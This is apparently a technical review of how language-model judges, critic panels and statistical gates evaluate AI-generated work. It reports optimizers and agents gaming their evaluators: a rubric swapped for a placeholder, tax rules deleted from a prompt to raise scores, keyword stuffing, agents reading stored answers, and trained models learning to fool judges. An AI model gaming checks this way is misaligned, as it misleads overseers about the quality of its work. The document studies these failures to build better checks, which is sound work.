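Requiring unanimity removes most false acceptances and nearly triples false rejections if the reviewers' errors are independent, but both effects are much smaller if the errors are correlated. Kong and colleagues' proof checker shows the same pattern. When all eight readings had to accept a proof, the false acceptance rate was still 15.0% and the false rejection rate only 20.6%. If the readings had been independent, false acceptance would have been practically zero and false rejection about 81%.

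Majority voting makes an error less frequent only if each judge makes that error less than half the time. Three independent judges that each accept 75% of faulty work would accept 84% of it by majority vote. This may be why majority voting among Jain's lenient judges caught so few of the invalid comments.

A majority can also suppress a correct objection. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested three judges on factual claims, some of which had conflicting evidence. In 27 cases the panel wrongly declared such a claim supported or refuted. All three judges made the mistake in 14 of these cases, and in the other 13 the majority overruled a judge that had identified the conflict. Letting any judge report a conflict raised the share of conflicts recognised to 89.3%, but accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67.0%, compared with a baseline of 78.0%.

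The veto can't help with the 14 cases where all the judges agreed. Kohli's nine judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

### Unanimous juries for database queries

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimous juries on SQL, a language for querying databases. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests about an online shop's data, 492 in total. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten test databases. The same six models then judged the queries, and the researchers tried every possible jury of one to six members.

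Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three accepted nearly all the correct queries and less than about 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

An extra member of a unanimous jury can only add rejections, so the direction of this change was certain in advance. The more useful result is how little the juries improved at telling correct queries from wrong ones. Ullah and Serwadda measured this with Youden's J, which is

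J = 1 − false acceptance − false rejection.

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1, the best single judges scored just under 0.4, and the best juries of two and three scored only slightly higher. The choice of members affected the score at every jury size, and juries that included the two strongest models were often among the best.

Five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every request, so the false acceptance rates are based on few wrong queries and are uncertain. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting. They argue for unanimity because a wrong query that the jury accepts can corrupt later decisions, while a person can still review a correct query that the jury rejects. Without that review, the correct query would be lost.

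### Judges with the same accuracy and different errors

A developer needs to know which way each judge errs before choosing a voting rule. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges decided whether 600 answers to very difficult questions were correct, with access to the official answers.

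All 60 designs were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but they made different kinds of errors. False acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The choice of model affected the kind of error even more. On items where a few designs disagreed with the rest, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false acceptances, while all of GPT-5.5's were false rejections. Reasoning effort had no significant effect on accuracy or on the kind of error.

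Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging the scores of two or three models or taking a majority vote. In a separate experiment, they had judges rate how positive or toxic sentences were, and averaging three models' scores reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. They did not report a similar test of majority voting on the 600 answers. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) offers some support for majority voting. Its three judges passed 42%, 54% and 64% of the same statements, so a majority vote at least makes the result depend less on which judge the developer chooses.

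The accuracy figures cannot show how often the judges shared a mistake. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the verdict of at least 90% of the designs as the correct label, so a mistake made by nearly all the judges would count as correct. The judges also saw the official answer, which made their task much easier than a critic's usual work.

### Adding a test to a panel

Because language models share many mistakes, a developer might add a mechanical check to the panel instead of another model. Shu had seven models vote on 3,241 programs, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of votes did not change noticeably, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

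All of this gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, because changing one vote cannot reverse a wider majority. On these close votes, the panel had wrongly rejected 33.7% of the correct programs, compared with 7.5% when the margin was wider. When at least five judges agreed, the panel had still accepted 39.1% of the faulty programs, errors that replacing one vote could not correct.

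Using the tests to settle every close vote raised accuracy to 85.6%. The tests alone reached 87.6%, and the best single judge reached 87.2%. The tests had an advantage because they were part of the full set that determined which programs were correct, so a correct program could never fail them. Even so, a program that fails a valid test is faulty regardless of the judges' verdicts, and a gate should reject it without a vote.

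## Reports from working systems

Reports from people who run critics in daily work can show that a certain kind of failure happens without a researcher planting it. The reports can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows the right verdict on every item. They also can't show which part of a system prevented a failure, unless somebody ran the same work without that part. Two reports from 2026 describe critics used over weeks or months. In both, the person who built the system also ran it and judged the results.

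### Agents ordered to refute a defect

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Language models can produce any number of plausible but false defect reports. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, closed their reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share they could confirm below 5%. Agarwal therefore had agents try to refute each suspected defect before reporting it.

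Each candidate went through four stages:

1. One agent argued that the defect was real, and two tried to refute it. The two opponents saw only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning could not sway them. A single refutation based on the code was enough to reject the candidate.
2. Two agents argued for the defect and three argued against it. One opponent saw the whole case so far, another saw only the claim, and a third, from a stronger model, saw a selective summary.
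3. An agent had to demonstrate the defect in a test. Other agents then challenged its severity rating, which came down in eight of nine measured cases.
4. A critic from another model family examined the case from a short summary. A candidate with a strong argument but no test could reach this stage provisionally, but nobody would report it without one.

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates (79%). In two later campaigns that used the finished procedure throughout, they rejected 25 of 30 (83%).

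These figures do not show how accurate the agents were, and Agarwal did not measure how many real defects they rejected. A 79% rejection rate would be too low if nearly all the candidates were false and too high if half of them were real.

Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence. Four of the security findings received an official vulnerability number, and maintainers adopted fixes for eight more. But about 36 candidates survived, so the report gives outside verdicts on only about a third of them.

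The report can't show which stage helped most, because Agarwal never removed one to see what would change. By his estimate, the first stage rejected about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of the rest. Those rates account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, which leaves almost none for the last two stages, yet he credits the critic from the other model family with about five. The estimates are rough because one person sorted the decisions into stages afterwards, and the procedure had changed along the way.

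### Unanimous and wrong

An early campaign used more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten reviewers, including a senior arbiter, unanimously confirmed a security flaw that did not exist. They had all relied on the same false assumption. A fresh session compiled the library and ran a short test, which refuted the claim. Agarwal then made the test compulsory.

The agents also made the opposite error. In another library, they unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought nobody could trigger it in practice. Another agent, assigned to look for a practical trigger, found one, and the flaw now has an official vulnerability number.

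Agarwal's conclusion that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself is too strong as a general rule, because the nine judges in Kohli's experiment were right on 91% of their unanimous answers. When a claim can be tested, though, agreement is a poor substitute for running the test.

A test can also mislead. One of Agarwal's tests seemed to confirm a flaw in the library, but the behavior it detected came from the test itself. The C++ standard is a text, so no program can test it directly. In a review of the standard, several agents from one model family confirmed a "defect" that was a deliberate design decision, recorded only in a list of changes between drafts. Another part of the review caught the mistake. The critic needed that list because the decision could not be inferred from the standard's wording.

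The critic from another model family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved, and three bugs that they had missed. As in Song's experiment, nobody can tell whether it caught these because it came from a different family or because it was better at the task.

Agarwal also compares the failed OpenSSL campaign with one on another library, where about 15 agents found two confirmed vulnerabilities. The second library may have had more easy-to-find defects, and the operator was learning throughout. More than 80 agents found nothing reportable in the Chrome browser. A person also chose the targets and overruled incorrect rejections, so the results do not show what the agents could do alone.

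### PROCTOR and its four roles

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, rewrites the prompts of agents that review contracts and check legal compliance. A related loop adjusts the prompt of a judge that rates code. Wahi ran them for several months and catalogued 11 kinds of failure.

PROCTOR divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and put it into effect.

| Role | What it does | What it cannot do |
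|---|---|---|
| Critic | explains why the agent failed certain cases | write prompt text |
| Optimizer | drafts a small edit to the prompt | run tests or apply the edit |
| Teacher | reads the edit and accepts or rejects it | change or apply the edit |
| Orchestrator | runs the checks and tests, and applies accepted edits | apply an edit that failed a check or that the Teacher rejected |

Despite its name, the Critic only diagnoses failures. The Teacher judges proposed edits, checking whether each one would work on new cases, fits the rest of the prompt, is concise and gives instructions that the agent can follow.

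Let S be the current prompt and p the edit. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher accepts it. The Orchestrator applies the edit only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1.

It then runs the agent again and keeps the edit only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. If an agent passed 14 of 17 cases before the edit and 13 afterwards, the Orchestrator would undo the edit however much the Teacher liked it.

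### A judge that saw the defect and praised it

The code judge was far too generous. One service requested memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so the service would eventually crash. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error. The judge described this as defensive programming and gave the program 4 out of 5. Telling such a judge to read more carefully probably wouldn't help, because it had found the defect but classified it as a strength.

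A language model judging contract reviews had trouble ranking faults. It failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly flagged a forbidden three-year term with automatic renewal.

Wahi tried to correct the code judge over six rounds and compared its scores with reference labels for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error, in points |
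|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (original rubric) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | a cap on scores for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | instructions to verify step by step | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | a cap for a second kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi reports a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, which is a fair comparison because the rubric stayed the same between rounds 5 and 6. The gain over the original prompt is only three directories. Each figure comes from a single run, so Mahmud's controlled test is better evidence that the order matters. Wahi also notes that the result does not mean rubric changes are generally ineffective.

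The judge had matched 80% of the labels on the 15 directories used to tune it, so Wahi treats the lower figure on all 54 as a sign of overfitting. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). But engineers labeled only the 15 and a model labeled the rest, so the drop could also come from differences between the judge's labels and that model's.

### Higher scores and worse work

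In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then answered in loose prose, and the program that read its answers recorded a default score of 3 for each one. This reduced the average error from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the gate selected the broken prompt as the best. A person found the mistake in an audit.

A constant score can be more accurate than a judge that is too generous. Suppose the correct scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.25 points on average, while giving every program a 3 is off by 0.5.

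A wrong label did more damage. The software that imported reviewers' decisions marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing from its record. One contract marked this way lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but this was counted as a false alarm because of the label. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score and left it unable to apply those rules to later contracts.

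In another suite, the judge compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's. The optimizer added an instruction for the agent to begin every explanation with a block of terms that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Some agents also scored 100% in early runs because they had read stored answers, whereas clean runs on the same suites scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The agents were exposed when they passed a badly written test case whose official answer no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such cases and investigates any agent that passes one.

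### Controlled tests of the same effect

An optimizer can exploit a judge's weakness just by keeping whatever scores well. Wahi's incidents had no control group, but several experiments have reproduced the effect under controlled conditions.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to produce more of the answers it had accepted. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. In a control, Zhou trained the model on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge did not become noticeably more over-optimistic.

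The wrong answers also fooled other models. Three judges from different families unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. This is another reason not to rely on a panel when the author can learn from its verdicts.

Zhou made the problems harder by not letting the model reason before it answered. When the model could reason, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by only 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate model has less room to exploit the judge.

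In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against a range of judges. Accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly help the smaller one. The more accurate judges were harder to fool, but even the best accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end of training. One accepted answer was right at every step except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

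Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used selection without training, which is closer to how PROCTOR works. A model wrote eight programs at a time, and the two with the best scores became the starting point for the next eight. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

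One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program joined the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. No visible test would have revealed the fault. Faulty programs already scored high in the first batch, so the loop may have mostly preserved an existing mistake rather than searched for one.

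Gozel then had the judge solve the task before seeing any programs and compare each program with that solution. This eliminated the faulty programs that scored high on the range task. On a task about reading written durations, however, their number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's solution was wrong.

A developer can easily check for this risk by asking the judge to solve the task a few times and testing its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range task in one of three attempts, so its success as a judge there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three and, with the ordinary judging prompt, gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task. The experiment had only four tasks, and two showed no effect because the programs were correct from the start.

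Which weakness a model exploits first depends on how often it gives each kind of bad answer, as well as how often the judge accepts that kind. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied worthless answers that judges sometimes accept, such as a single bracket, and multiplied these two rates for each kind. If a model gives one kind 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those, 1.2% of all its answers earn an undeserved reward this way. For a kind that appears 1% of the time and passes 90% of the time, the figure is only 0.9%, so the model should exploit it later.

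This product predicted which weakness the model would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in six. The models almost never gave such answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues first had to train them to do so occasionally. Still, a developer who tests a critic should include the faults that the writer of the changes tends to produce, even if the critic misses other faults more often.

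### Why mechanical rejections outrank the judge

PROCTOR rejects any edit that fails a mechanical check, even if the Teacher would approve it. The Teacher reads text that the Optimizer wrote to get the Teacher's approval. After a rejection, the Optimizer receives the Teacher's objections and can try again, up to three times. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better than the earlier versions, or it may only be more likely to get this Teacher's approval.

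The mechanical checks run first and reject an edit if it:

- adds more than one example;
- changes more than two instructions, or more than five if the Critic has asked for a larger restructuring;
- tells the agent to read files, search or run commands;
- stops the prompt from parsing or changes the agreed output format.

No argument can reverse these rejections. The checks also take very little compute. In one run with 100 test cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the agent used about 45 million.

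*Local-First RSI* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of gate in a small test, using planted edits that were worthless but designed to appeal to a judge. The judge kept 8 of 11, while a fixed check that compared the output with a stored reference kept none. The judge was a fairly small model, and the result does not show how many useful edits either gate would have kept.

Over about 50 rounds of editing, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by PROCTOR's fixed rules. Six were of edits that had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher but lowered the agent's score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. It's hard to predict an edit's effect by reading it. When the Optimizer ended a section with an instruction not to call missing tools, it fixed two of four stalled cases. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it appeared at the top with a statement that it took priority.

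The count of 13 is an imperfect measure of the gate's success. It includes the broken prompt with the placeholder, which the gate had promoted and a person had caught. It also includes two edits with too many examples. The Optimizer's instructions allowed up to three examples, while the check allowed one, so these edits may have followed the only limit it had been given.

Fixed code also caused some of the worst failures. It assigned the default scores and imported the wrong labels. Another fixed rule compared an agent's quotation with the reviewer's and required at least half of all the words in either to appear in both, so it failed agents that had correctly quoted only the important sentence.

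The final test only compares two pass rates, but in the two suites of free-form contract work, a language model decides whether each case passes. If an edit gets more passes from that model without improving the work, R rises and the gate keeps the edit. The edit that filled explanations with the judge's preferred terms would pass the final test this way. The removal of the tax rules would also pass, because the labels were wrong. How large a gain should count is a separate, statistical question.

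Wahi lists three failures for which PROCTOR has no mechanical fix, including judges ranking a trivial fault above a serious one and rejecting a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. He proposes score caps and opposing roles to counter excessive generosity, but has not measured whether they work. The search for forbidden instructions also finds only phrases that someone has listed.

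### Comparison with reports that have baselines

Each account depends largely on one person's classification of events. Wahi used a single model family and mostly small test suites, and cannot release the system for others to examine. Only one suite was large enough for a useful test on unseen cases. On that suite, the agent gained 9 of 81 training cases and 2 of 19 unseen ones, which is weak evidence that the edits generalize.

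The incidents are more convincing, especially where a test or an outside decision settled the matter. They show that ten reviewers can agree on a flaw that does not exist and that a score can rise while an agent loses a correct rule, but not that instructions to refute or a separate Teacher made either system better than a simpler one.

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues at Google (2025) had an agent attempt to fix 174 reported bugs. A language model judged the patches that passed the builds and existing tests, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. About 14% of the patches the model judged worked, which provides a baseline for measuring how much its judgments helped. Keeping only the patches that it approved in a yes-or-no verdict raised the share to just 16%, while keeping only the tenth with the highest confidence scores raised it to 29%.

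The model accepted 28% of the bad patches when it first wrote down what a correct fix would require, compared with 64% for a version without this step. But the version without this step also read the agent's full working record, while the other saw only the patch and the test results. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because the agent's reasoning persuaded the model.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to a falsifying critic. Models wrote tests meant to pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. They produced such a test for 4.0% of changes when they treated the change as faulty, and for 7.9% when they first worked out what the change was for and what might go wrong. This is some evidence that a critic does better with specific claims to attack than when it is only told that something is wrong,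 although a failing test may just reflect an intended change.

Most of these failures were false alarms. Language models and fixed rules filtered them, and the language models reduced the work for human reviewers by about 70%. The team took 41 of the remaining cases to engineers, who confirmed 8 as real faults, 4 of them serious. When the models identified a false alarm, they were right about 98% of the time, but Becker and colleagues point out that this means little because almost every case was a false alarm.

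Even this team did not measure how many real faults its filter discarded. Agarwal could estimate the equivalent figure by testing a random sample of the 135 rejected candidates. For PROCTOR, Wahi could run the same suites with and without the Teacher and have people check the results.

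## How much a pass proves

A developer can calculate how much a critic's approval proves from the critic's two measured error rates, the share of the work that was faulty to begin with, and the number of tries the author gets.

### One hundred proposed changes

Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes are faulty. A lenient critic passes 96% of the sound changes and 75% of the faulty ones, much like a typical judge in Jain's experiment. A strict critic passes 70% of the sound changes and 3% of the faulty ones, which is within the range Mahmud measured for reviewers of hardware code.

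| | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes passed | 86.4 | 63 |
| Faulty changes passed | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Sound changes rejected | 3.6 | 27 |
| Faulty changes rejected | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| Faulty share of the passed changes | 8.0% | 0.5% |

The lenient critic only reduces the share of accepted changes that are faulty from 10% to 8.0%. The strict critic reduces it to about 0.5%, but 27 of its roughly 37 rejections are wrong.

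Before the review, the odds that a change is sound are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by s/a, where s is the share of sound work that the critic passes and a is its false acceptance rate. This ratio is 1.28 for the lenient critic, which raises the odds to 11.5 to 1, and about 23 for the strict critic, which raises them to about 210 to 1. A critic's approvals can therefore be strong evidence that a change is sound even if most of its rejections are wrong.

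Which critic is better depends on what each error costs. If a false acceptance costs the shop $500 and a false rejection costs $100, the lenient critic's errors cost 7.5 × 500 + 3.6 × 100 = $4,110, and the strict critic's cost 0.3 × 500 + 27 × 100 = $2,850. If a false rejection costs $200, the totals become $4,470 for the lenient critic and $5,550 for the strict one. The strict critic is then worse than no critic, since accepting all ten faulty changes would cost $5,000.

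The strict critic is the better choice only if a false acceptance does more than 3.25 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only 1 change in 100 were faulty, that threshold would rise to about 36 times, because the strict critic would still reject nearly 30 sound changes but would have far fewer faulty ones to catch.

### Correcting a pass rate

A developer often sees only the share of changes that passed. If g is the true share of sound work, the expected pass rate is

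P = g·s + (1 − g)·a.

The first term is the sound work that passes and the second is the faulty work that passes. In the example, P is 93.9% for the lenient critic and 63.3% for the strict one, although both reviewed the same changes. Solving for g gives

g = (P − a) / (s − a),

which returns 90% for both critics.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for results from model judges. The raw pass rate is too high when g is below a/(a + 1 − s) and too low when g is above it. That threshold is about 95% for the lenient critic and 9% for the strict one, so for nearly any batch of work, the lenient critic's pass rate is too high and the strict critic's is too low.

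The denominator, s − a, is Youden's J, the score that Ullah and Serwadda used for their juries. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The lenient critic's J is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in P becomes an error of nearly five points (1/0.21) in g. For the strict critic, the same error in P becomes an error of 1.5 points in g.

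The developer also has to estimate s and a from labelled work, which adds error. Suppose experts label 100 sound and 100 faulty changes, and the lenient critic then reviews an unlimited number of new ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula would still give a 95% confidence interval for g of about 73% to 100%. If the experts instead labelled 200 randomly chosen changes and the developer ignored the critic, the interval would be about 86% to 94%.

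Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With each of the seven judges they examined, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that it was better to use the labels to correct it.

The correction assumes that the critic has the same error rates on the new work as on the labelled work, although the share of sound work may differ. If the labelled faults were easier to spot than the new ones, a will be too low and g too high. If the lenient critic passed only 70% of a new batch, the formula would give g = −24%, which is impossible, so the critic's error rates must have changed or the batch must be very small.

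*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for a judge in a working system, and argues that when such a judge finds no defects, the true defect rate can't be bounded without independent human labels. The paper measured recall over patterns of failure rather than individual turns of a conversation, so its figure can't be used to calculate a bound. With a reliable recall figure for individual turns, a long run without detections would be enough to set one.

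### Repeated attempts

These figures describe one review of each change. If an author submits 20 faulty changes and the strict critic passes each one independently with a probability of 3%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

With the lenient critic, two attempts are enough for a 94% chance.

Feedback breaks the assumption of independence, because each proposal depends on the critic's verdict on the previous one. Suppose the critic rejects the refund rule after trying three $40 claims on the same day. The author then adds a limit of one unapproved refund per order per day. The customer can still make the three claims on three different days, but a critic that tries only same-day claims will no longer find a fault.

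If each objection raised the next faulty version's chance of passing by just one percentage point, from 3% on the first attempt to 22% on the twentieth, the chance that at least one would pass would be 93%. Feedback can also help, since an author may fix the fault. Without feedback, the chance may be lower than the 46% expected from 20 independent attempts at 3% each, because a critic that reliably recognises one kind of fault will reject it every time. Experiments on training against a judge, such as Zhou's, show that feedback can make faulty work more likely to pass.

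### Betting against a null hypothesis

Repeated attempts cause the same problem when a gate compares test scores. An agent that tries hundreds of edits on the same few test cases will find some that score higher by luck. Similarly, someone who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every case and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive much more than 5% of the time.

E-values avoid the second problem. A test starts from a null hypothesis, such as that a new version of the refund instructions is no better than the old one. An e-value is computed from the data by a rule whose result is never negative and is at most 1 on average if the null hypothesis is true. A larger e-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026).

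*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the e-value as the payoff of a sceptic's bet. Say you start with $1 and run both versions of the instructions on the same customer requests. You ignore the requests that both versions handle correctly and those that both get wrong. Before each remaining case, you bet half your money that the new version wins. A win multiplies your money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. After two wins, a loss and another win you have

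1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 ≈ $1.69.

If the two versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, and your average wealth stays at $1. Your current wealth is the e-value.

Suppose you accept the new version as soon as you have $20. In a fair game, no rule for when to stop can raise your average final wealth above $1. If you reached $20 in more than one of every 20 games, the average would exceed $1, so the chance of ever reaching it is at most 5%. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often you check your winnings. Eight straight wins are enough to reach $20, but with one loss you need ten wins.

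A version that wins 60% of the decisive cases is a real improvement, but if you bet half your money on each one, your wealth will typically shrink by about 3% per case. If you bet a fifth, it will typically grow by about 2% per case, and you will need roughly 150 decisive cases to reach $20. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the right fraction depends on the size of the effect you expect. You have to choose it before the results come in.

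### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies e-values to scientific hypotheses. Its system, POPPER, tries to refute the null hypothesis, for example, that a gene has no effect on an immune protein. Refuting the null supports the researcher's hypothesis, whereas a falsifying critic would try to refute the researcher's hypothesis itself.

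One agent designs a test of something that must be true if the null hypothesis is true. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the values. A second model, the relevance checker, discards tests that do not bear on the null hypothesis. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value with

e = κ·p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

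POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and validates the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the maximum allowed error rate. Huang and colleagues set α to 10%, so the product had to reach 10.

In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2. The first test, on interactions between proteins, gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second, on gene activity across tissues, gave p = 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave p = 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, so POPPER validated the hypothesis. (The figures fit κ = 0.5, with the failed third test counted as p = 1.)

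Huang and colleagues measured false validations by shuffling the columns of their data so that the null hypothesis was true. They used 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which covers six fields, and two sets of hypotheses about genes that affect the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. Each cell in the table gives the results in that order. All rows except the last use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

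| Version | False hypotheses validated | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 8.2% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 58.0% / 59.1% |
| No relevance checker | 13.4% / 34.0% / 30.0% | 61.0% / 89.7% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% / 26.4% / 17.3% | 74.1% / 80.0% / 65.0% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% / 78.0% / – | 84.4% / 83.5% / – |

Nine biologists and biostatisticians did about as well as POPPER on the interleukin-2 hypotheses but took nearly ten times as long. With so few people, the study could have missed a sizeable difference in accuracy.

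The guarantee holds only if each test really follows from the null hypothesis, each p-value is valid given the earlier results, and the decision to stop depends only on data already seen. A language model judges whether the tests follow, and the results without the relevance checker show how much depends on that judgment. The checker rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, and human raters rated 77% that way. Haiku's results show that a formula can't make up for bad tests. Shuffling the data may also have removed misleading correlations that real data contain, so the error rate in real use could be higher.

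Even if the 10% limit on false positives holds, a validated hypothesis can still be more likely false than true. If 10 of 100 hypotheses were true, and POPPER validated 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, it would validate 6 true hypotheses and 9 false ones.

### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the same betting test to agents that modify themselves. It points out that these agents usually keep any change that raises their score on a small set of test cases. The test runs the old and new versions on the same cases, bets half its wealth on the new version whenever only one is right, and accepts the change if its wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, it rejects the change.

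ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate used 40 problems, and 120 fresh ones showed whether each accepted edit had really helped. In the main experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so the proposer could make one large improvement by removing it. The results are averages over five runs:

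| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that did not help | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | keep if the score rises | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | keep if the score rises | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

The difference in gain for the 3B model may be due to chance, because the usual rule's results varied a lot between runs. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations with the 1.5B model, since it could stop early.

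In another experiment, the prompt had no planted fault and the models answered with some randomness. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most one edit in three runs for each model size.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments. The results therefore support comparing versions case by case and requiring a clear difference more than they support e-values in particular. PACE also misses some real gains. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, PACE captured 14 of the 18 available points.

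PACE's 5% limit applies to each edit separately. If an agent proposed 20 useless edits and each had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%. Reusing the 40 problems weakens the guarantee further, because earlier results on them may have influenced the new edit. Code could check the answers in the experiment, but if a critic decided which version won each case, a high e-value would show only that this critic preferred the new version.

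*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar gate with newer models and harder tasks. Its gate can give a newly broken case more weight than a newly fixed one. If a broken case counts double, for instance, a new version must win more than two-thirds of the decisive cases. With DeepSeek-V4 on one mathematics benchmark, the usual rule accepted edits that broke 36.5% of the cases the agent could already solve. SAGE reduced this to zero and raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but its guarantee also covers only one comparison at a time.

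### A limit for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that an agent accepts even one useless change in an entire run. They set a total risk δ and allow attempt number k a risk of

δ / [k(k + 1)].

These risks never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%, so a bettor would need $40 to pass on the first attempt and $2,200 on the tenth. The test for each attempt must also be valid given everything before it, which usually means drawing fresh cases.

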